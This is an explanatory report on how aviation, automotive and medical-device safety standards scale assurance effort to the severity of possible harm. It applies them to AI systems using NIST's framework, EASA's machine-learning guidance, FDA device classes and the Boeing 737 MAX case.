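# Aviation and healthcare safety practice applied to AI: matching risk management to the severity of possible harm

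## Background: hazard, severity and NIST's advice on safe AI

Aviation and medicine, where a faulty machine can kill, have long matched their safety work to the harm a failure could do. The builders of an airliner's flight controls must give regulators far more evidence than the supplier of its reading lights, and a ventilator maker must give more than a bandage maker. Since January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has advised developers of artificial intelligence to learn from such fields. The advice takes up about two hundred words in section 3.2, "Safe", of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

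NIST begins its advice on safe AI with a definition from an international standard: a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The conditions have to be defined because nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere. A developer therefore has to declare where and how the system will operate, and the evidence of safety covers only those conditions.

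NIST says that risks of serious injury or death "call for the most urgent prioritization and most thorough ..." This is the principle of proportionality, that the effort put into assurance should grow with the risk, above all with its severity. Assurance here means the planned work that gives people justified confidence that a system is safe enough.

NIST advises starting safety work as early as planning and design, and recommends simulation, in-domain testing and real-time monitoring. Simulation means running the system in an artificial version of its surroundings, where a crash does no harm. In-domain testing means trying it in the real setting, with the real users and equipment. Real-time monitoring means watching the system while it works. Somebody must also be able to shut the system down, modify it or step in when it departs from its intended or expected behaviour. NIST gives no detail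 on how to do any of this. It says developers should take cues from safety work in fields such as transportation and healthcare, and follow any existing standards in their own sector.

A few other entries in the framework are firmer. NIST expects a developer to demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, that the risk remaining after all precautions is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. Organisations should also decide in advance who is responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system that does not behave as intended. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the developer can manage the risk.

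NIST's advice is voluntary and very general. An aircraft engineer can look up an assurance level for software and a device maker can look up a class for a product, and each level or class carries specific duties. NIST provides no tiers, numerical targets or named tests. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear. NIST says organisations should take that from their regulators or sector, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist.

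This is a fair approach because NIST wrote for every sector at once, and severity depends on use. One image classifier may sort holiday photographs while a very similar one looks for tumours, so a single document cannot easily fix one bar for both. But this defence is only as good as the sector rules it relies on. A developer whose product belongs to no regulated sector has no such rules to follow and sets its own bar.

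The framework is also under revision. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, the administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Safety is not on that list, so the plan gives no reason to expect a different section 3.2. NIST describes a revised version as in progress. Meanwhile the agency still offers version 1.0 for download on the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it also announced, in April 2026, a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure. (Newer federal documents may use other words for the subject. A White House order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, leaves existing legal definitions alone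 for now.)

### The basic terms, and a risk matrix

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a primer that the US Department of Transportation produced with NASA, defines most of the vocabulary that safety engineers use. One of its examples, an automated car that has to notice pedestrians, can illustrate all of these terms. A camera feeds images to a trained model, the model marks the people in each image, and the car brakes for them.

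*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. In this example, it is the pedestrian's broken leg or death. NIST also counts harm to groups, organisations and society, but the methods of aviation and medicine developed around bodily harm. A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as the car moving towards a pedestrian whom the model has missed. A hazard does not always lead to harm, because the pedestrian may jump clear or a person in the car may brake, and much of safety engineering consists of making harm less likely to follow from a hazard. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of its probability. At walking pace the car might bruise someone, and at 60 kilometres an hour it might kill them. *Probability* is the likelihood of an event, on a scale from 0 to 1.

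*Risk* combines the last two. Yu and colleagues describe it as overall expected harm, which for a single hazard comes to a simple product:

risk = probability × severity

The product is harder to use than it looks. Suppose that the car brakes for a shadow on one trip in 1,000 and bruises a passenger, and that on one trip in 10 million it hits and kills a pedestrian whom the model missed. The bruise is 10,000 times as likely as the death. So the two risks are equal if a death is exactly 10,000 times as bad as a bruise, and somebody has to choose that number. Engineers often avoid the choice by using a *risk matrix*, a grid that sets severity against probability and gives each combination a grade. A small one for the car might look like this (the grades are only an illustration):

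| Severity | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a passenger's bruise | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: a pedestrian's broken leg | Medium | High | High |
| Fatal: a pedestrian's death | High | High | Unacceptable |

The grid deliberately gives severity more weight than likelihood, so a rare death gets a higher grade than frequent bruises, even if multiplying the two would rank them the other way. NIST's sentence about serious injury and death goes further. Read literally, it calls for the most thorough process for everything in the two lower rows, however unlikely the harm is. Yet in its general guidance NIST defines risk by probability and magnitude together, and asks for the same "most thorough" process for the risks an organisation judges to be highest. The two rules can therefore lead to different processes for a hazard that could kill but almost never will.

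The main reason to put severity first is that people can judge it before they can measure likelihood. Anyone can see before the first test drive that a car at 60 kilometres an hour can kill a pedestrian. Learning how often the model will fail to detect a pedestrian takes a great deal of driving, and until then the likelihood column in the risk matrix is a guess. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low.

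Grading systems by the severity of possible harm has its own weakness, because almost any system could contribute to a death. A navigation app, for example, might send an ambulance down a closed road. If a remote possibility is enough, nearly every system falls into the most severe category, and the grading no longer separates one system from another. Someone has to decide which chains of events are direct enough to count, and NIST leaves that decision to the organisation.

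Once a hazard has been graded, the developer tries to reduce the risk. In the process Yu and colleagues describe, developers identify, assess and mitigate hazards during design and again in operation, because some hazards appear only in use. At the design stage, the car's engineers might add a radar as a second way of detecting people. In operation, the car might pull over when fog sets in. Each remedy can fail and create a new risk. For example, a radar that mistakes a drinks can for an obstacle could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Some risk always remains, so Yu and colleagues treat safety as a judgement that the remaining risks meet the required limits.

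A *safety case* is the usual way to set out that judgement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the car, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to carry passengers on certain streets, in daylight, below 50 kilometres an hour. Narrower claims about each hazard support the top claim, and test results and simulations support the narrower claims. This structure lets a critic challenge a specific step in the argument, for instance by asking how many of the pedestrians in the test images were in wheelchairs.

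### Why trained models strain the older methods

Safety engineers have one family of methods for hardware and another for software. A trained model fits neither very well.

Hardware wears and breaks at rates that engineers can measure, and a common remedy is to add a spare. If two brake circuits each fail on one trip in 1,000, both will fail on the same trip about once in a million trips (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), but only if their failures are independent.

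Software does not wear out, and a second copy of a program contains every mistake in the first, so spares help much less than they do for hardware. Engineers check safety software mainly by tracing the links between its requirements, code and tests. Suppose one requirement is that the car must brake when its radar detects an obstacle closer than the stopping distance. After a programmer writes the code for this, a reviewer follows each line back to the requirement it serves, and each requirement forward to its code and tests. This reveals any requirement that was never implemented, and any code that serves no requirement and so might make the car do something nobody asked for.

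Developers train a model to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output matches the marks. A reviewer can trace the system's ordinary code, but most of that code multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same in a cat detector. The weights make the system detect pedestrians, and a reviewer cannot pick out the ones that serve a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs". In a list of differences between AI and traditional software, NIST says developers cannot document AI-based practices to the standard expected of conventional engineering "for all but the simplest of cases". It adds that even working out what to test is difficult.

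A model can also fail when no part of the system is broken. For example, a car's model may fail to detect a man in a dark coat who steps out from behind a van at dusk, even though the camera works, the processor carries out every instruction correctly and the weights are the ones the developer installed. A mechanic would find nothing to repair, and a spare computer running the same model would have missed the man too. If the model misses such people once in 1,000 encounters, two copies also miss them once in 1,000, whereas two systems that failed independently would both miss them only once in a million. A second model trained on different data would do better than a copy, though perhaps not by much, since people who are hard to see in one set of images may be hard to see in another.

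In older systems, a human operator often caught such cases. Yu and colleagues point out that people have traditionally done much of the work of handling hazards, and that fully automated systems tend to cope worse with unexpected circumstances. Automation also removes some hazards, such as tired or distracted drivers. But when a person and a system share control, the hazards of both remain, and their interaction creates new ones.

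Because such tracing isn't feasible, developers rely heavily on statistics about how often the model is right on images they kept out of its training. These statistics are useful only while the test images resemble the streets where the car drives. NIST lists several problems with data that can undermine this kind of testing. The data may never have represented the place of use, as when a developer trains a model in a sunny city and sells the car in a snowy one. For some tasks, the correct answers needed for a test do not exist or are not available. The data may also become outdated. A mechanic can measure wear in brake pads, but a model's performance can get worse while its weights stay the same, for example when electric scooters fill the streets. Engineers call this *drift*. It can make a safety case that was sound at launch unsound even if nobody has changed the car, and NIST expects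 AI systems to need more frequent maintenance because of it.

Unlike a carmaker, the developer of an AI model may not know what product it is helping to make. Many developers now train a model and supply it to other companies, which build it into their own products, and NIST observes that the developer of an AI system often lacks information about how others may use it. The company that deploys the model may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. As a result, neither company may have listed the hazards, which has to be done before anyone can assign a severity to them.

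## How aircraft and car standards turn severity into required rigour

Aircraft engineers list hazards before they settle a design, because most later safety requirements follow from that list. For a new airliner, the manufacturer's safety engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working, worked at the wrong time or worked incorrectly. They then rate how severe the effect would be, largely on paper. This early rating can determine years of later work, because it sets how rare the failure must be and how much checking the software needs.

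### From a failure to an assurance level

Engineers call this first step a *functional hazard assessment*, and an industry guideline, ARP4761A, describes how to do it. It produces a list of *failure conditions*, each with one of five severity ratings. For large passenger aircraft, the ratings have these consequences:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives (with independent checking) |
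|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | A passenger's screen goes dark | No target | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 (2) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 (5) |
| Hazardous | Crew too stretched to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 (18) |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 (30) |

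The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from a rough calculation that regulators still print in their guidance. Historically, airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

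10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody had counted the 100, so the target is a sensibly derived convention rather than a measurement. It is still very strict. At the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would experience a given catastrophic condition about once in 333 years.

The standards also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will stick only once in ten billion hours, the aircraft must be able to survive a stuck valve. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

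Probabilities work well for parts that wear out but poorly for design mistakes, because a programming error is either in the software or not, and no handbook lists how often programmers make such errors. For design mistakes, aircraft engineers therefore set a required level of effort instead of a probability. ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, links each severity rating to a *development assurance level* (DAL), from A for catastrophic down to E for no safety effect. The level determines how many objectives the software team must meet under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

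An objective is something specific the team must show, such as that the code matches its detailed requirements. At DAL D, the team mainly tests the software against its top-level requirements. At DAL C, it must also review the detailed design and the code, and its tests must run every statement in the program. At DAL B, the tests must also take every branch both ways. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. In a rule such as "lower the flaps if the speed is low and the pilot has pulled the lever", for example, one pair of tests would vary only the speed and another only the lever.

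The number of objectives rises most from D to C, by 36. From C to A it rises by only 9, but the number that somebody other than the original author must check rises from 5 to 30, so the extra rigour at the top of the scale is largely independent checking.

### One function, two levels

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied this chain to a small AI system in *ML meets aerospace*. Their research prototype recognises which device is plugged into each socket of an aircraft computer. It measures how the voltage changes with the current, and a neural network compares the curve with those of known coloured LEDs. After recognising the lights, the system switches them on and off. An airline could use it for ordinary cabin lighting or for the emergency lights that guide passengers out of a dark cabin.

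Luettig and colleagues asked how the function could fail. If the system detects nothing, the lights stay off. They rated this as having no safety effect for cabin lighting, because the emergency lights would be bright enough, but as hazardous for emergency lighting. If the system detects wrongly, the severity depends on the error. Confusing two LED colours is harmless. Mistaking a healthy light for a broken one is minor, because it only brings maintenance forward. Mistaking a dead light for a working one is major, because it leaves an unnoticed gap in the emergency lighting. The system might also mistake another device for a light, drive current through it and start a fire, which is catastrophic.

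A function gets its level from its worst failure condition, so the emergency version is at DAL A. A fire from this cause may then happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, no single failure may cause it, and the software team must meet 71 objectives. Luettig and colleagues concluded that parts of the emergency system needed backups of a different design to satisfy the rule on single failures. They put the cabin version at DAL D, which has 26 objectives. Even if both versions used the same network, the emergency version would need 15 times as many independent checks.

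ARP4754B lets designers develop two independent parts at DAL B instead of the stricter DAL A if both must go wrong before a catastrophe can happen. This makes sense for conventional systems, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Assuming independence is riskier for trained models, which may all fail on the same inputs.

### How cars differ

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They start from a similar list of hazards, but severity is only one of three ratings. Engineers rate severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They rate *exposure*, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time). They also rate *controllability*, the chance that the driver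 or someone else on the road can avoid the harm, from C1 (at least 99% of people could) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

The standard combines these three numbers in a table, and adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the most demanding grade, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

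Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway. A lorry close behind could hit it and kill someone, so the severity is S3. If a vehicle follows that closely for about 5% of driving time, the exposure is E3. If fewer than 90% of the drivers behind could stop in time, the controllability is C3. The total is 9, or ASIL C. The engineers might then limit how hard the system can brake on its own, so that 95% of following drivers could stop in time. That changes C3 to C2, and the function drops to ASIL B.

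A carmaker can therefore give a deadly failure a low grade. A failure rated S3 for severity, E1 for exposure and C1 for controllability totals 5, and the standard then requires only ordinary quality management. Aircraft engineers also consider what the crew can do, but they include it in the severity rating and set a probability target for the result. Neither approach fits a literal reading of NIST's sentence about death and serious injury, because both require less rigour for a potentially fatal failure when a person is expected to step in.

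The car method makes that expectation visible, which is useful when automation changes it. Imagine a driving assistant that stops braking for the traffic ahead. With an attentive driver at the wheel, engineers might rate this S3, E4 and C1, a total of 8 and ASIL B. In a driverless taxi nobody can press the pedal, so C1 becomes C3 and the same fault is at ASIL D. (ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. For a pedestrian detector that works as built and still misses someone, carmakers turn to a companion standard, ISO 21448.)

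### EASA's two scales for AI

If aviation regulators had applied DO-178C to neural networks unchanged, its design assurance levels (DALs) would have lost much of their meaning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) attributes this to how test coverage works. In ordinary code, a test runs some lines and skips others, so engineers can measure how much code they haven't tested. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. The coverage rules that separate DAL A from B and C would all be equally easy to meet.

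The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wrote a separate set of objectives for machine learning in Issue 02 of its concept paper on the subject, published in March 2024. Many of them belong to *learning assurance*, which covers the data, the training and the checking of the trained model. EASA uses two scales to decide which objectives apply.

One is the assurance level, which an applicant gets from the safety assessment as before. The other is the *AI level*, which describes how much authority the system has relative to the human:

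| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1A and 1B: assistance | The human makes every decision and carries out every action. At 1B the system helps with the choice. |
| 2A and 2B: teaming | The system can choose and act, and the human oversees it and can override it at any time. |
| 3A and 3B: advanced automation | The system has full authority. At 3A a human watches from a distance, and at 3B no human takes part. |

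EASA describes the scales for a system's authority and the danger it poses as "rather independent". A system that only highlights runways on the pilot's display could be at Level 1A and still be safety-critical, if a runway drawn in the wrong place might lead a crew to land on a taxiway. A system that dims the cabin lights by itself has more authority but can do much less damage.

For each objective, EASA's table shows whether an applicant at a given assurance level must meet it and have it checked independently, must meet it without that check, or may decide whether to meet it. The table also shows the AI level at which each objective starts to apply, which for some is Level 2A or 2B. Fewer objectives are therefore binding for systems that are less critical and have less authority. Every applicant must still complete all of EASA's trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety, security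 and ethics assessments.

The AI level suits systems that have a human user. When Luettig and colleagues applied the concept paper to their light controller, many objectives were irrelevant because nobody works with the controller directly. EASA has since described a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user and no link to decisions. Level 0 would not cover a controller that also operates the lights.

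### The limit on criticality

EASA is not yet accepting applications for the most demanding columns of its table. In Issue 02, it says it will initially accept only applications whose AI components contain nothing at DAL A or B, at the top two of the four software assurance levels (SWAL) in one standard for air traffic systems, or at the top three assurance levels (AL) in another. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with machine learning in aviation and that nobody has yet worked out how an applicant could meet some of the objectives at the highest levels.

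The limit is stricter for systems on the ground than for those in the air. EASA's table treats DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 as roughly equivalent, yet under the limit EASA accepts DAL C but not the other two. The limit is stricter still for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and EASA will accept only the lowest level on each scale, such as DAL D. In the lighting example, the cabin version could go forward but the emergency version could not.

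EASA also rules out lowering the level of items inside an AI component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a developer must apply the full rigour of the model's assigned level, and cannot reduce it on the grounds that the model is only one part of a larger system. Without this rule, an applicant could try to avoid the criticality limit by dividing a function into parts with lower levels.

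The limit appears to exclude few current ideas for using AI in aerospace. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles on the subject and rated only three of the applications they found as hazardous. Much of the research was about less critical work, such as predicting when parts will need maintenance. The limit does exclude some applications that could prevent accidents, and they also found that systems for interpreting camera images tended to be both critical and complex.

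### What the newer documents keep and change

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA took a step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications, which EASA says respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, up to Level 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal classifies AI systems by their authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion, so it keeps both scales. It also keeps an initial limit on criticality and does not allow a system to keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and release the new version through a controlled change.

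The proposal does not yet connect to the existing rules for aircraft, crews or air traffic control. EASA left that to the second NPA in what AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as a two-stage proposal. The second NPA was still to come on 10 September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

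EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA mentions no change to the criticality limit in its announcement. A developer could therefore have guidance for a system with full authority but no route to approval if the system's failure could bring down an aircraft.

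In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) restated the underlying principle that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. The paper also applies this principle to software tools. An AI tool needs formal approval if engineers rely on its output unchecked in safety work, but may not need it if they fully and independently check everything it produces. The rule is sensible, though people may check a tool less carefully if it is nearly always right.

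The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual products before writing general rules, whereas EASA wrote general guidance first and planned to approve products under it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the first such products, a tool from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace (Cofer's employer) that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Because the pilot can always ignore the advice, the function was at DAL D, which was one reason Collins chose it.

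Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its *operational design domain* (the declared conditions in which it is meant to work), along with details of the training data and test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules, and recorded this in a document that applies only to that design. Such agreements give the regulator experience with a real product at low risk. They are less helpful to the next company, because it cannot look up what it has to do.

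The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is supposed to bring the two regulators together. The first version will cover only DAL C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft at the start of October, with a target date of 31 December.

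### Does more process mean fewer failures?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's deeper worry is that the draft standard emphasises how developers build a model over how well the finished model performs. This is an old objection to assurance levels in general. A DAL describes what the developers did, and nobody has shown that software at DAL A fails 100 times less often than software at DAL B. The 10⁻⁹ figure next to DAL A in the severity table applies to the failure condition as a whole, and engineers do not include a software failure rate when they calculate that condition's probability.

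Defenders of assurance levels reply that nobody could measure such a rate before an aircraft enters service, because a billion hours of flying is about 114,000 years. They also note that airliners have depended on critical software since the 1980s, and that investigators have traced very few serious accidents, if any, to code that departed from its requirements.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby offer a more precise way to connect process with failure rates. Careful checking, on their account, increases the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, so the expected failure rate is:

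probability that a fault exists × failure rate if it does

If thorough checking leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault, and a faulty program would fail once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. These numbers are only illustrative, and the first is very hard to justify in practice, but they show how a thorough process could support a claim that no test could.

This reply is much weaker for a trained model. A network that recognises runways or pedestrians will get some inputs wrong, and its developers know it. The first term in the product is therefore close to 1, so the product depends almost entirely on the second, the rate at which the model fails. That favours the FAA's view. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the deployed model and show that it meets them. These properties include its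 expected error, how confident one can be in an output, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

But process still has a role, because a measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, and somebody has to check where the data came from. The difference between the regulators is therefore partly one of emphasis. The limits of testing also help to explain why everyone is starting with the least severe conditions. Testers can gather direct evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours, the target for a minor condition. They would need some other kind of argument for a rate of one in a billion hours, and no regulator has accepted one for trained models yet.

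### When the severity rating is wrong

The required rigour depends on the initial severity rating, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a rating that was too low. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software without machine learning that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

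Boeing's engineers rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". They assumed that pilots would quickly notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and trim the aircraft, and if necessary switch off the motor that moves the tail. The activation would then only add to the crew's workload. A major rating allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on single failures does not apply.

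In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each repeatedly activated MCAS. In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor fault itself, which also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on the two flights had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these warnings, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

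Earlier, Boeing had more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without changing the rating. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, rather than the usually assumed four, and had considered the result catastrophic.

More rigorous software work would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS did what its requirements specified, and a team working to DAL A would have verified the same requirements more carefully. A catastrophic rating would have helped by ruling out a design that depended on one sensor. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and is limited in how often and how strongly it can act.

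The low ratings of the first AI systems rest on the same kind of assumption. Collins's altitude tool is at DAL D because a pilot can reject a bad recommendation. This is much more plausible than Boeing's assumption, since a crew in level cruise has minutes to think and normally needs a controller's permission to change altitude. It would be less plausible for a system that advises pilots seconds before landing, even at the same AI level. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who count on a pilot's response take into account all the alarms and indications the pilot would face at that moment, and this applies to both systems.

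## How medical device rules turn severity into required rigour

Makers of medical devices also rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and regulators consider this when deciding how much proof a device needs. They use several grading schemes that measure different things, so one product can get a middling grade in one and the top grade in another.

One example is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool for detecting sepsis made by the company Prenosis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can kill quickly, so doctors try to treat it early. The tool takes up to 22 items from a patient's electronic record and puts the patient in one of four groups by their risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. Hospitals may use it for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The system does not itself send alerts, according to Fierce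 Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*.

### The hazard analysis

For nearly every device, the manufacturer starts with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. The manufacturer writes down what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. It estimates the severity and probability of each harm and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it, checks that the remedy works and has not created a new risk, and weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit. It keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale and corrects the analysis if necessary.

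Engineers who use the standard often split the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. Suppose 200 patients with sepsis pass through a hospital in a year and the tool puts 20 of them in the lowest risk group. If doctors examine everyone carefully anyway, they might still treat 18 of the 20 in time, leaving two delays. If they have come to trust the score, they might treat only 10 in time, so the same software would lead to ten delays instead of two.

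All 20 of these errors can happen without a fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeats a 1996 rule in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that manufacturers should identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". The rule suits trained models well, because they make mistakes even when they work exactly as built. The FDA also recommends AAMI CR34971, a companion to ISO 14971 that covers machine learning.

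ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings or training. For example, having a sepsis tool withhold its score when too many inputs are missing is better than telling doctors in the manual to check the inputs themselves.

### FDA classes and routes to market

The FDA puts devices in three classes, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) and high risk (Class III). Makers of devices in every class have general duties, such as reporting injuries and running a quality system. The class also largely determines how a device reaches the market.

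Most Class I devices can go on sale without a review. For a typical Class II device, the maker files a *510(k)* notification to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A Class III device needs *premarket approval* (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls into Class III by default, but its maker can file a *De Novo* request asking the FDA to put the new type in Class I or II.

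Prenosis made a De Novo request for the ImmunoScore in May 2023, and the FDA (2024) put it in Class II the following April. The FDA named delayed treatment as one of the risks, and a delay in treating sepsis can be fatal. A tool for a deadly disease can still be in this middle class because the legal test is whether the FDA can set conditions that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

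The FDA calls these conditions *special controls*, and they apply to every later sepsis tool of the same type. The maker must test the software on patients representative of those it is meant for, with data kept out of training, and report its accuracy for separate hospitals and patient groups. The maker must also examine what happens when inputs are missing or change slightly, show that the intended users can interpret the score correctly, and have a plan for monitoring performance after release. The conditions do not set a minimum accuracy, although the maker must justify its performance goals clinically, and they do not require evidence that patients recover more often when doctors use the tool.

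The FDA also lists overreliance on the score as a risk. Its remedies are a test of whether users understand the tool, information alongside each score, and labelling that tells doctors not to base a decision on the score alone. Most of these are the weakest kind of control in the ISO 14971 ranking. If doctors ignore the labelling, the device has no other protection against this hazard.

Once the FDA has accepted a new type of device, later products can use the first one as a predicate. In 2018 it granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, Viz.ai software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and notifies a specialist. This created a Class II category, "radiological computer aided triage and notification" (Federal Register, 2020), and makers of similar tools now use the 510(k) route. The software runs alongside the normal reading of the scan and doesn't remove any case from the radiologist's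 queue, which helps to explain why a tool for such a dangerous condition is not in Class III.

According to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, Viz.ai's evidence included a standalone study of the software and old radiology reports that showed how long specialists normally waited to hear about a case. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* (2025) sets out the special controls for this category, which still require makers to measure how well the triage works (for instance, whether doctors review urgent images sooner) as well as the algorithm's accuracy. Triage performance is closer to a benefit for patients than accuracy alone, though a faster notification helps only if somebody acts on it.

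### IEC 62304 and the care taken over software

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, governs how carefully a company develops its code. It is the nearest medical equivalent of DO-178C, with three classes instead of five levels:

| Class | Worst injury a software failure could cause | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Plan the work, write requirements, test the finished system |
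| B | Non-serious injury | Also design the architecture, and test the units and how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write and check a detailed design for every unit |

The standard requires engineers to assume that the software will fail, which makes severity more decisive than it is for cars. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, so the ImmunoScore would be in Class C.

However, a 2015 amendment lets manufacturers count safeguards outside the software, including hospital procedures. If those safeguards make the risk acceptable, the software goes into Class A, however severe the worst injury could have been without them. A manufacturer could argue that doctors examine every patient with suspected sepsis anyway, which could move the tool from the top class to the bottom one on paper. That argument would be weak for the hospital in the sepsis example above where doctors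 trust the score.

The FDA asks a similar question in its 2023 guidance on software documents but does not let makers count safeguards when answering it. It wants fuller documentation if, without those safeguards, a failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone. However, the FDA says it generally does not assess compliance with its quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k). The agency reviews the documents and test results a company submits, but for most AI devices it does not inspect the development process before clearance.

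Even the work required for Class C software would reveal little about a trained model, because a detailed design covers the code around the model and not its weights.

### The IMDRF matrix and Europe's Rule 11

Regulators from several countries work together in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In 2014 it published a matrix for software that is a medical device in its own right and not part of a machine. The matrix sets the patient's condition against the role of the software's information:

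| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact on patients. Software "drives" care if it helps with a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease, and "informs" care if it only offers options or gathers information. The ImmunoScore would be in category III, because sepsis is critical and the score helps doctors recognise it. In the IMDRF's examples, software is in category IV if doctors use its analysis of a scan to choose the treatment for an acute stroke.

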